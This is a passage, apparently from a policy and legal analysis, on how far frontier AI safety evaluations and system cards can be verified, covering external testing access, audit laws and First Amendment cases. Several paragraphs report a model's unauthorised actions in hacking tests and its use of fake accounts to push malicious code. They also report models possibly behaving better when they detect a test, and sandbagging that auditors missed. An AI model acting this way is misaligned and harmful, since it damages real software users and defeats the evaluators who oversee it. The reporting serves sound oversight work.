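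STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could earn full marks for a clear account of a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. They also limited the first version to benchmarks and say it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials. That leaves out many of the evaluations companies run. In 2025 Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological-risk evaluations, but only about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's.

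A report that earns full marks under STREAM may still not let another team repeat the test. STREAM requires one sample question and answer, not the raw outputs, and the model, the scaffold or the questions may be private.

### How three system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which shares three authors with STREAM, applies STREAM to system cards from spring 2025. OpenAI's card for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. For seven criteria, none of the three cards met even the minimum. No card gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a description of the results that would have changed its conclusion.

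The missing details could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test in an easier format, where the model picks a single answer, and reported that both scored 59%. When SecureBio later ran the harder all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's scores didn't show. OpenAI's card named the format, but a reader would have needed to know the test well to see why it mattered.

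Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When the scorers added published results for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and roughly the same on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test.

Scoring the cards also took judgement, despite a rubric meant to minimise it. Two of the three reviewers scored most of the tests separately, then all three met to resolve their differences and settled a few disputes by majority vote. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the results. They also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so newer cards may score better. Reviews like this need only the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* likewise assessed how verifiable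 Anthropic's card was without testing the models.

### Testers with access

A few outside groups get to use the model before its release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists, for one developer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. SecureBio tested biology, METR tested whether the model could automate AI research or commit sabotage, and Apollo Research looked for deception.

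Outside testers rarely have long to examine a model before its release. The blogger miclchen collected published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking its work.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
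| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations, and none of these testers had that long. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the release. It expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to design, and declined to give a formal assessment. If a system card says only that outsiders "were involved", a reader can't tell a three-week study from a case like Apollo's.

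The kind of access also matters. With the most basic access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer could. Deeper access can include a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic said in 2025 it had given government researchers unreleased configurations, early safeguards and internal security information. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The request is sensible, but the auditors in AISI's own sandbagging game had such access and still missed one of the two underperforming models.

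This access depends on the developer's consent, and lately on governments too. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong notes that some weeks earlier AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 hacking test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Also in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had checked them. On October 12 the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access. But its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

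#### When outsiders and developers compare results

Outside testers have often agreed with the developer. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own conclusions about automating AI research. But readers learn of this agreement from Anthropic, and it doesn't cover biology. SecureBio makes readers less dependent on developers by publishing some of its reports separately. In one, it concluded that pre-release versions of a model might still help experts with sophisticated planning, which it called a critical concern.

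The clearest disagreement, between AISI and Anthropic, followed Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026. Both found it the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were in a test.

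Their figures also differed greatly. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the attack rate in AISI's simulations fell from 60% to 0.3%, while the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations fell from roughly 80% to about 30%. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different things, so both sets of figures can be accurate. But someone who saw only AISI's figures might think the problem had nearly disappeared. Two teams with good access to the same model can each confirm what it did in their own tests and still disagree about what it would do elsewhere.

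### What a company may leave out

SB 53's redaction rule lets the developer decide what to remove for reasons of secrecy or security, and does not require an outsider to approve the redactions first. The developer must keep the full text for five years, which presumably helps the attorney general obtain it later in an investigation or a lawsuit.

A developer may not need the redaction rule, because SB 53 requires only "summaries" of assessments and results. If Heron's developer left the token limit and answer key out of its summary, it would have redacted nothing and so would probably have nothing to justify. Developers could omit many of the details in STREAM this way.

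Genuine security concerns usually justify withholding less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) advises companies to publish one sample question per benchmark with hazardous details removed, such as the name of the virus. It also recommends describing the methods in full whenever the benchmark is public, and describing the participants in any human trial. A company would have trouble arguing that disclosures its own industry recommends are too dangerous.

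### What can an Illinois auditor confirm?

California's legislators dropped a plan for independent audits that would have started in 2030 before they passed SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records. Illinois became the first state to require such audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

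From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main section, which covers safety frameworks and reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read those versions on the developer's premises and take no notes.

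The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe what the auditor examined and how. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state also receives a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads everything.

Suppose Heron promises in its framework to run four biology tests, fine-tune the model before each one, and have a named officer record a decision in writing before release. An auditor could find the logs of all four tests, compare the published figure of 45 with the raw outputs, and check the date on the officer's decision. But if Heron promised only "a holistic assessment of biological risk", the auditor could check little more than whether the company had written one. A company with a vague framework would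 therefore pass its audit more easily, and the public would learn less from the result.

No file at the company could prove that Heron "does not provide meaningful uplift". The auditor may still have to examine that sentence, because the section under audit also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's own experts had found Heron very useful to novices, the auditor should notice the conflict. If the auditor found no conflict, that would show only that the sentence is consistent with the company's evidence, which may be limited.

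Industry groups opposed the audits partly on these grounds. The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to a bulletin by the law firm Akerman. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, responded to doubts about who would do the audits by pointing to a growing field that includes large accounting firms. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) counter that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist.

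The audit mainly checks whether the company did what it promised. An auditor can establish that a filter was running on the day of release without knowing how many attackers it would stop. TechNet's objection would be strong if auditors had to certify that a model was safe, because *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge even whether biological safeguards work. The word "substantially" and the assessment of internal controls still leave room for opinion, as they would in a financial audit.

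### Three degrees of verifiability

Anyone with enough skill can verify some findings from published material. Verifying others requires access to the company's models or records. A finding is verifiable only in principle if some observation would settle it but nobody is in a position to make it.

| Finding | Degree | What a check would take |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a threshold, or the date of a system card | By the public | Reading the published documents |
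| A downloadable model's score on a public test | By the public | Running the test again with the same settings |
| A score on a private test, or the effort spent on elicitation | By someone with access | The questions, settings, grading rules and raw outputs |
| Which safeguards were running, and who made the decision | By someone with access | The company's systems and internal records |
| "We cannot rule it out" | By someone with access | The company's evidence, and its standard for ruling a danger out |
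| The model makes no large difference to novices on one laboratory task | By someone with access | A large trial |
| "The model does not provide meaningful uplift toward biological weapons" | In principle at most | A definition of "meaningful", and evidence from real attempts to build weapons |
| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | None | A value judgement, which no observation can settle |

The public can sometimes partly check a finding about a model it can't download. Anyone can ask Heron questions through the developer's service, but filters may block the dangerous ones, and the company may have changed the model since the test. Outside evaluators also publish scores. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of its biology results that covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Readers can use it to see whether a developer's score looks plausible, but they have to trust SecureBio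 because its most useful tests are private.

OpenAI's finding that Astra meets its Critical threshold for hacking belongs in the middle group, because someone with access could repeat the attacks it is based on.

A developer can also move some findings up the table. If Heron's developer let people download the model and published the 100 questions with its settings and answer key, the public could verify the score of 45, but publishing the questions would spoil the test. These releases would be much less help in verifying the sentence about biological weapons, because the company doesn't have the missing evidence.

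## How have courts treated laws that compel companies to report on risk?

Heron's developer has no record that could prove its sentence about biological weapons, so a law that requires the sentence requires a judgement. Companies in other industries have already gone to court over such laws. The warning-label cases concerned a sentence or two that the government wrote for a package or a shop counter, whereas SB 53 requires a company to write a whole report in its own words. Since August 2024 the Ninth Circuit has decided four cases about compelled reports, and in November 2026 it heard a fifth. It would also hear the appeal if a developer challenged SB 53 in a federal trial court in California.

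| Case | What companies had to report | Level of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024) | Risks that their online services pose to children | Strict | Blocked |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024) | How they define and moderate hate speech, disinformation and similar posts | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (August 2025) | Large drug-price rises and the reasons for them | Intermediate | Upheld |
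| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 2026) | Greenhouse gases from their own operations | Intermediate | Still in force |
| The same case | Greenhouse gases from suppliers, customers and others | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| The same case | Financial risks from climate change | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| *xAI v. Bonta* (trial court, March 2026) | Summaries of AI training data | Intermediate | Still in force; appeal pending |

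### Harm to children and hateful posts

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, covered online services that children were likely to use. Before launching one, a company had to assess in writing how the service's design and data handling might harm children, for example by showing them harmful content. The company then had to set a timetable for reducing those risks. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued.

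The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and kept the duty blocked. Companies had to say what might harm a child, which the judges regarded as an opinion rather than a plain fact. The companies then had to act on that opinion by keeping the content away from children, which in the court's view made them censors for the state. The judges thought California could have protected children with less interference in speech, for instance by encouraging content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws.

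Companies had to give these assessments only to the attorney general, and only on request. That did not save the law, because the First Amendment can apply even when the government is the only audience. The court accepted that a duty to measure and report certain other risks of a service might not raise a First Amendment problem. It objected to this duty because the risk companies had to report was that children would see speech the state disliked.

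Three weeks later the same judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned another California law, AB 587. It required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated posts. They had to state whether their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and supply any definitions. They also had to report how many posts they had acted on in each category. A trial judge had applied Zauderer review and let the law stand.

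The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. A company that publishes its terms of service is describing its product, but the judges thought AB 587 went further. A company that sorted its decisions into the state's categories would reveal what it considered hateful or false and imply a view on whether anyone should moderate such posts at all. The court held that this was not commercial speech and that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce these provisions.

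The ruling covered the counts as well as the definitions. Even an exact count of the posts a company had removed as disinformation would depend on the company's opinion of what disinformation is.

### Drug prices

Oregon requires drug makers to report to the state when they raise the price of a medicine by 10% or more in a year, if it costs at least $100 a month. The report must give the price, what the company spent on research and marketing, and the factors that contributed to the increase. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, persuaded a trial judge that the requirement violated the First Amendment, but in 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it.

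The hard part was explaining why such a report is commercial speech, since companies don't write one to sell a drug. Judges usually consider whether speech promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, but they developed those tests for advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief in the xAI case, quotes the court as saying that the tests don't suit reports written "out of legal obligation, not economic motivation". The court therefore treated speech as commercial if it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction, even when it doesn't clearly fit the usual tests.

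A price fits that description easily. The factors behind a price rise fit it less easily, because a company chooses which ones to mention and outsiders can't easily check its account. Still, the company is explaining a decision it has already made about its own product. It does not have to forecast anything or say what price would be fair.

The dispute may not be over. In July 2026, according to the same brief, an application for a stay in the case was pending.

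### Climate reports

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* is the most useful of these cases because the same judges reviewed three kinds of report together. The case concerns two climate laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, both of which apply to large companies that do business in California. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

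SB 253 divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own boilers, vehicles and other equipment. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, such as those from a supplier's factory or from a customer driving a car the company made.

The US Chamber of Commerce and five other business groups, including the American Farm Bureau Federation, challenged both laws. In the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Otis Wright of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law because he thought both regulated commercial speech. The Chamber appealed, arguing in its *Opening Brief* (2025) that the laws compel noncommercial speech and should face strict scrutiny.

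On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled partly for each side. The law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the main passages of Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion.

#### A company's own emissions

Nguyen held that Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports are commercial speech. They contain factual information about a company's own operations that investors can use to decide where to put their money. She compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a greater risk of poor returns. Companies do not have to accept blame, attach moral significance to their emissions or endorse California's climate policy. The figures therefore differ from the phrase "DRC conflict free", which the D.C. Circuit had treated as a confession of moral responsibility.

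The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether Zauderer's easier test was available. It accepted that California had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in cutting emissions. It credited studies in which emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under similar reporting mandates. The business groups argued that California could have limited the duty to public companies or estimated emissions itself, but the majority did not think the state had to do either.

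California also claimed an interest in preventing misleading speech, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the record did not show that companies routinely mislead people when they talk about climate change, and that lobbying against climate laws while using green branding was not inherently misleading. The reporting duty therefore survived without the interest in preventing deception that the Supreme Court had relied on in Zauderer.

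#### Other people's emissions

The majority held that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech, even though a supplier's carbon dioxide emissions are as much a physical fact as the company's own. It reasoned that the reports concern the scattered conduct of third parties and so are "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations and its dealings with investors. The requirement was therefore subject to strict rather than intermediate scrutiny.

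Suppliers and customers hold the emissions data, so a company must either collect it from them or estimate it from industry averages and other proxies. The majority again counted this against California, because it thought neither method accurate enough to justify forcing companies to publish the results. It also found the link between these emissions and an investor's decisions too remote, and California had offered no relevant evidence that reporting emissions reduces them.

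The level of review made a difference. For Scope 1 and Scope 2, the majority was not persuaded by the argument that California could produce its own estimates. For Scope 3, it listed state estimates and voluntary reporting among the less burdensome alternatives that defeated the law. The results might have differed anyway, because Scope 3 data is more burdensome to collect and the evidence for its benefits was weaker. But under strict scrutiny, a state has to explain why it did not use an alternative that it could largely ignore under the lower test.

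#### Climate risk

The majority rejected the whole of SB 261. It found that the law compelled "subjective ideological assessments" and in effect made companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question" about climate change. According to Morrison Foerster, those assessments required companies to predict uncertain events, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make normative judgements about how climate change should influence their business models and plans.

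Reporting on risk differs from reporting emissions data. A haulage company can work out how much diesel it burned last year by adding up its fuel receipts. Receipts cannot confirm a forecast that new laws will probably make diesel lorries unprofitable by 2035, and whether the company should start replacing them now depends on what it values. In the majority's view, such statements go beyond economic information tied to a transaction, and requiring them makes a company express value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state.

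SB 261 failed strict scrutiny because California could have informed investors by encouraging voluntary disclosure and reduced emissions by regulating them directly. The state also had not shown that the risk reports would cut emissions.

The majority described four features of SB 261: a forecast, a value judgement, a political controversy and a framework imposed by the state. Because all four were present, the ruling doesn't settle whether one alone would lead to the same result. For example, an estimate of how likely a warehouse is to flood is a forecast, but it involves few values and little politics.

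#### A divided court

Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined both of the 2024 rulings, dissented in part, agreeing with only some of the results reached by the majority, Nguyen and Judge Kiyo Matsumoto. The split makes further review more likely. WilmerHale put the deadline for asking a larger panel to rehear the case at around November 23, and The Dispute Index listed no such request when it updated its account that day. The losing side could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

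The ruling is preliminary, like those in *NetChoice* and *X Corp.*, and decides only whether the state may enforce the laws while the case continues. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, the court affirmed Wright's refusal to block Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting and reversed the rest. Companies' first reports were due on November 10, the day after the decision.

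The trial court now has to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If not, California would probably lose the power to enforce the whole law, including the part the Ninth Circuit found likely to be constitutional.

### Training data

*xAI v. Bonta* is the case closest to AI evaluations in its subject, though not in what companies must disclose. It concerns California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026, and requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build it. The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Developers have complied in very general terms. *Can California force AI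 companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused xAI's request to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

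xAI argued that California was really trying to influence its models' viewpoints. It quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal answered that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself censored a model or told a developer which data to use. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but he thought they were entitled to do so.

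Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny, although xAI itself had argued for Zauderer review. Even under that test, he found that xAI had not shown it would probably win. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the summaries. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail, because evidence might show that such general summaries are of little use or that the law requires more than necessary. He then paused the case while xAI appealed.

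#### The appeal

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, arguing that California was forcing it to speak about how it builds its model, Grok. It also argued that the law was too vague, that forced disclosure of trade secrets was an unconstitutional taking of property, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. Three weeks after Bernal's ruling, xAI (2026) had already argued more broadly, in a brief to the US Supreme Court, that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle".

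In its reply, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California called the summaries "classic commercial speech". It argued that they help people compare systems and see where a system's limits and biases may come from. It added that xAI had not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish.

Two groups supporting California wanted the court to go further than Bernal had. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label and asked for Zauderer review. The Knight Institute's brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), proposes a relaxed standard for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. Either standard would relieve California of having to show that its law was no more extensive than necessary.

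LawAI, a research institute that is not a party to the case, doubts some of xAI's arguments. xAI objects that AB 2013 exempts certain security and defence systems, but exempting a system because of its purpose does not obviously favour one viewpoint over another. xAI also suggests that public concern about biased AI makes the disclosures controversial, as abortion did with the clinic notices in NIFLA. LawAI notes that the law requires developers to report the sources and technical characteristics of their training data, not whether it is biased.

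The judges heard argument on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question was fair, because the state's definition of commercial speech could cover almost anything a customer might want to know. The court had published no decision by November 28, and developers still have to post their summaries.

### Where the rulings agree and where they conflict

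States have won when a law requires a company to report on its own product or past conduct and the report gives buyers or investors information they can use. They have lost when a law requires an opinion on a contested subject or an account of what other people did. The Ninth Circuit blocked Scope 3 emissions reporting even though those emissions are measurable in principle, so a required disclosure must also be about the company and connected to a transaction, not just factual.

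Scope 2 has two features that resemble what the majority disliked about Scope 3. The power station that supplies a company's electricity usually belongs to someone else, and companies often calculate Scope 2 emissions from an average for the local grid. The best reason to treat the two differently is probably that a company chooses how much electricity to buy and has bills that record the amount. But many companies also choose their suppliers and keep the invoices, so the difference is one of degree.

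The cases are harder to reconcile when a company has to give reasons. Courts have let Oregon ask drug makers why they raised a price, but have not let California make social media companies classify their moderation decisions. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit took a view closer to the Oregon ruling when it reviewed an SEC rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. It treated the explanations as factual and uncontroversial under Zauderer, although it faulted the rule on other grounds. A company's account of its own motives can apparently count as fact, at least when it concerns financial decisions rather than hate speech.

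The rulings on risk leave the most uncertainty. In NetChoice, the Ninth Circuit suggested that states might be able to require companies to measure and report some risks. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the Sanchez majority objected to "predictive judgements about uncertain future conditions", along with the values and politics involved. Prediction can't be the whole objection, because public companies have long had to describe the main risks to their business, and much of ordinary securities law would then be in doubt. A court could read Sanchez narrowly, as a case about climate politics, or broadly, as a rule against compelled forecasts. The business groups would prefer the broad reading, but the narrow one fits better with NetChoice's suggestion that some risk reporting might be allowed.

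No court in these five cases has upheld a reporting requirement under Zauderer review. In Sanchez, Nguyen relied on the factual character of the emissions data earlier in the analysis, to explain why the reports were commercial speech. A judge who considers a required statement subjective may therefore apply strict scrutiny without asking whether the statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The xAI panel could return to Zauderer review for company reports, or it could leave the question open, as the Sanchez majority did.

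## Would a court treat evaluation results and threshold decisions as facts?

No court has ruled on a law that makes AI developers report dangerous capabilities. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, so any forecast has to rest on the cases about phones, weedkiller, drug prices and greenhouse gases. xAI has challenged two other AI laws, California's on training data and Colorado's SB 24-205 on discrimination by AI systems. HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge stayed enforcement of the Colorado law in April at the request of both sides, so that case has not tested compelled disclosures.

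New suits could come soon if challengers follow xAI, which sued over California's training data law just as it took effect. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The xAI appeal could decide much of the matter before anyone challenges SB 53. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that would undo laws already in force. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes an argument that could lead to such a ruling, in which xAI asks courts to limit Zauderer review to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. A system card does not obviously do either, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose Zauderer's lenient test even if everything in the card were factual.

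### Is a system card commercial speech?

Under the Ninth Circuit's recent approach, a judge would ask this question before asking whether evaluation results and threshold decisions are facts. If the answer is no, strict scrutiny applies, and the law probably fails.

Evaluation results describe a product that the developer sells, which helps the state's case. However, buyers may have little use for results about dangerous capabilities, because the danger falls on other people. A hospital choosing between models would want to know how well each one answers medical questions, but it is less clear what it would do with a score on virology troubleshooting.

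The state's better argument is that these findings matter to investors. Greenhouse gases also harm mostly strangers, but the majority in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* accepted that a company's own emissions matter to people deciding where to invest. A model that could help a terrorist exposes its developer to lawsuits, new regulation and perhaps a forced withdrawal from the market. Those risks seem at least as relevant to an investor as a factory's carbon dioxide emissions. The state would need evidence for this, though, because these laws were written to prevent catastrophes, not to protect investors.

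### One sentence at a time

Suppose a state required all six kinds of sentence in the Heron report, and a court followed the Ninth Circuit's recent cases.

| Sentence in the Heron report | Likeliest treatment | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| "We gave Heron 100 written questions about failed virology experiments, without internet access." | A fact; the requirement survives under Zauderer or intermediate scrutiny | Fairly sure |
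| "Heron answered 45 correctly, below our pass mark of 50." | The same | Fairly sure |
| "Heron cannot reliably troubleshoot virology experiments." | A factual claim that experts might dispute; intermediate scrutiny, and the requirement probably survives | Moderately sure |
| "Heron would not significantly help a novice make a known pathogen." | A judgement about what strangers could do; strict scrutiny is more likely than not | Not very sure |
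| "Heron has not reached our capability threshold for biology." | A fact if the judge reads it as a report of a company decision, a judgement if the judge reads it as a claim about weapons | Close to a coin toss |
| "The remaining risk of releasing Heron is acceptable." | An opinion; the requirement fails strict scrutiny | Fairly sure |

The sentences about method and score resemble disclosures of Scope 1 emissions because they report what the company did and measured. A challenger would probably cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*, where even an exact count of removed posts depended on the company's opinion of what disinformation is. Heron's count similarly depends on an answer key. But virologists can usually agree on why an experiment failed, so they can correct a wrong key, whereas no expert can correct a company's definition of disinformation.

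A challenger could also object to the setting in which the number appears. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) separates "purely descriptive numbers" from safety claims, and counts a number as descriptive only if its author doesn't use it to support a conclusion about safety. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its score as the result of a catastrophic-risk assessment, which ties the score closely to such a conclusion. This objection is weak as long as the developer can add that 45 correct answers don't prove anything about weapons.

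The sentence about acceptable risk is the easiest to classify, and none of the three statutes requires it in so many words.

SB 53 requires summaries of the developer's assessments and of "the results of those assessments" without listing these sentences separately, so a judge couldn't strike out one phrase, as the D.C. Circuit did with "DRC conflict free". To keep the scores and drop the conclusions, a judge would have to read "results" as test results only. That reading could help California save the rest of the requirement.

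### The developer's tests and the state's definition

The first argument for treating the results and decisions as facts is that the developer tested its own product against thresholds it wrote. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges in *X Corp.* suggested that a state could make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. A safety framework is an existing policy of that kind, and a system card describes how a model fared under it. Also, unlike the glyphosate sellers, Heron's developer never has to print a sentence it believes to be false.

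This argument assumes that the developer already has the results, which is only partly true. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework that covers thresholds, and to comply with it. A company that had never tested for biological risk would have to start testing and then publish what it found. That looks more like *NetChoice v. Bonta*, where the law required companies to form an opinion about harm to children. California could answer that running a test is conduct, which a state may require much as it requires safety inspections. That answer works for the tests, but less well for a written opinion that the company would otherwise never have formed.

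Opponents also object to the state's vocabulary. Legislators defined "catastrophic risk," down to the number of casualties, and its boundaries are a policy choice on which California and New York at first differed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes an earlier version of New York's bill that would have counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it. New York later adopted California's broader definition.

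In *AI and the First Amendment*, a panel discussion published by the venture capital firm a16z, appellate lawyer Allon Kedem explains why this might matter. Discussing the social media cases, he argues that making a company describe its policies in the government's terms already changes its message. Sokhansanj and Arnold are more sympathetic to transparency laws, but they similarly advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

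The objection is weaker against SB 53 than it was against California's social media law. Defining hate speech means taking a political side, whereas hardly anyone disputes that 50 deaths are a catastrophe. Developers can also state their thresholds in their own words, and Anthropic and OpenAI have largely kept the ones they had before the law. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because the law, on its face, gives the state no power to call a model good or bad.

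People do dispute whether AI models pose such risks at all. A company whose leaders think the worry is fanciful would have to publish a report organised around it. The company could report that it looked for such risks and found none. But California's climate-risk law would apparently have let companies do the same, and the Sanchez majority still found that law probably unconstitutional.

### "We concluded that"

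Heron's developer could rewrite its determination as "On March 3, our safety officer concluded that Heron had not reached our threshold." That sentence is true if the officer reached that conclusion, even if Heron later helps someone make a weapon. Meeting minutes could confirm it. A state could then argue that it is compelling only a factual statement about the officer's opinion.

Courts have accepted similar disclosures. Oregon can require drug makers to say why they raised a price, and the Fifth Circuit treated companies' reasons for buying back their own shares as factual. The judges who upheld Berkeley's phone notice read it as a report of what the Federal Communications Commission had decided.

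But this argument would turn any opinion into a fact once someone put "we believe" in front of it. By this reasoning, a state could order a newspaper to publish which candidate its editors privately prefer, because an honest answer would be a true statement about the editors. No court would review that order leniently. In *X Corp.*, a company's definition of hate speech was also a fact about the company, but the law still faced strict scrutiny. In the glyphosate case, the majority read "IARC classified this chemical as probably carcinogenic" as a message about the chemical.

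The Ninth Circuit heard a version of the argument in Sanchez. According to Mondaq's *What’s Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, counsel said at the hearing that a company can disclose supply-chain risks from the war in Ukraine without commenting on the war. Similarly, a company that supports climate policy could report that climate change poses no material risk to its business. The majority still concluded that the law compelled subjective judgements.

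So the words "we concluded" can't turn a determination into a fact for legal purposes. It may matter more that the company acted on the conclusion. A drug maker that explains a price rise is explaining something it did. Similarly, a company's safeguards depend on its threshold determination, which has a date and a responsible official. "We treated Heron as having reached the threshold and turned on these filters" describes conduct, unlike a statement of an editor's private preference. This is probably a state's best defense of a required determination, at least if the company would have made the decision anyway.

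If the state defends the determination as only a fact about the company's decision, it can't easily claim at the next stage that the public learns from the same sentence what Heron can do. It would have to show why people benefit from knowing the decision itself. It could say that customers and investors want to know how cautious a company is, but that is a more modest benefit than a warning about weapons.

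### Fuel economy and other measurements that depend on a method

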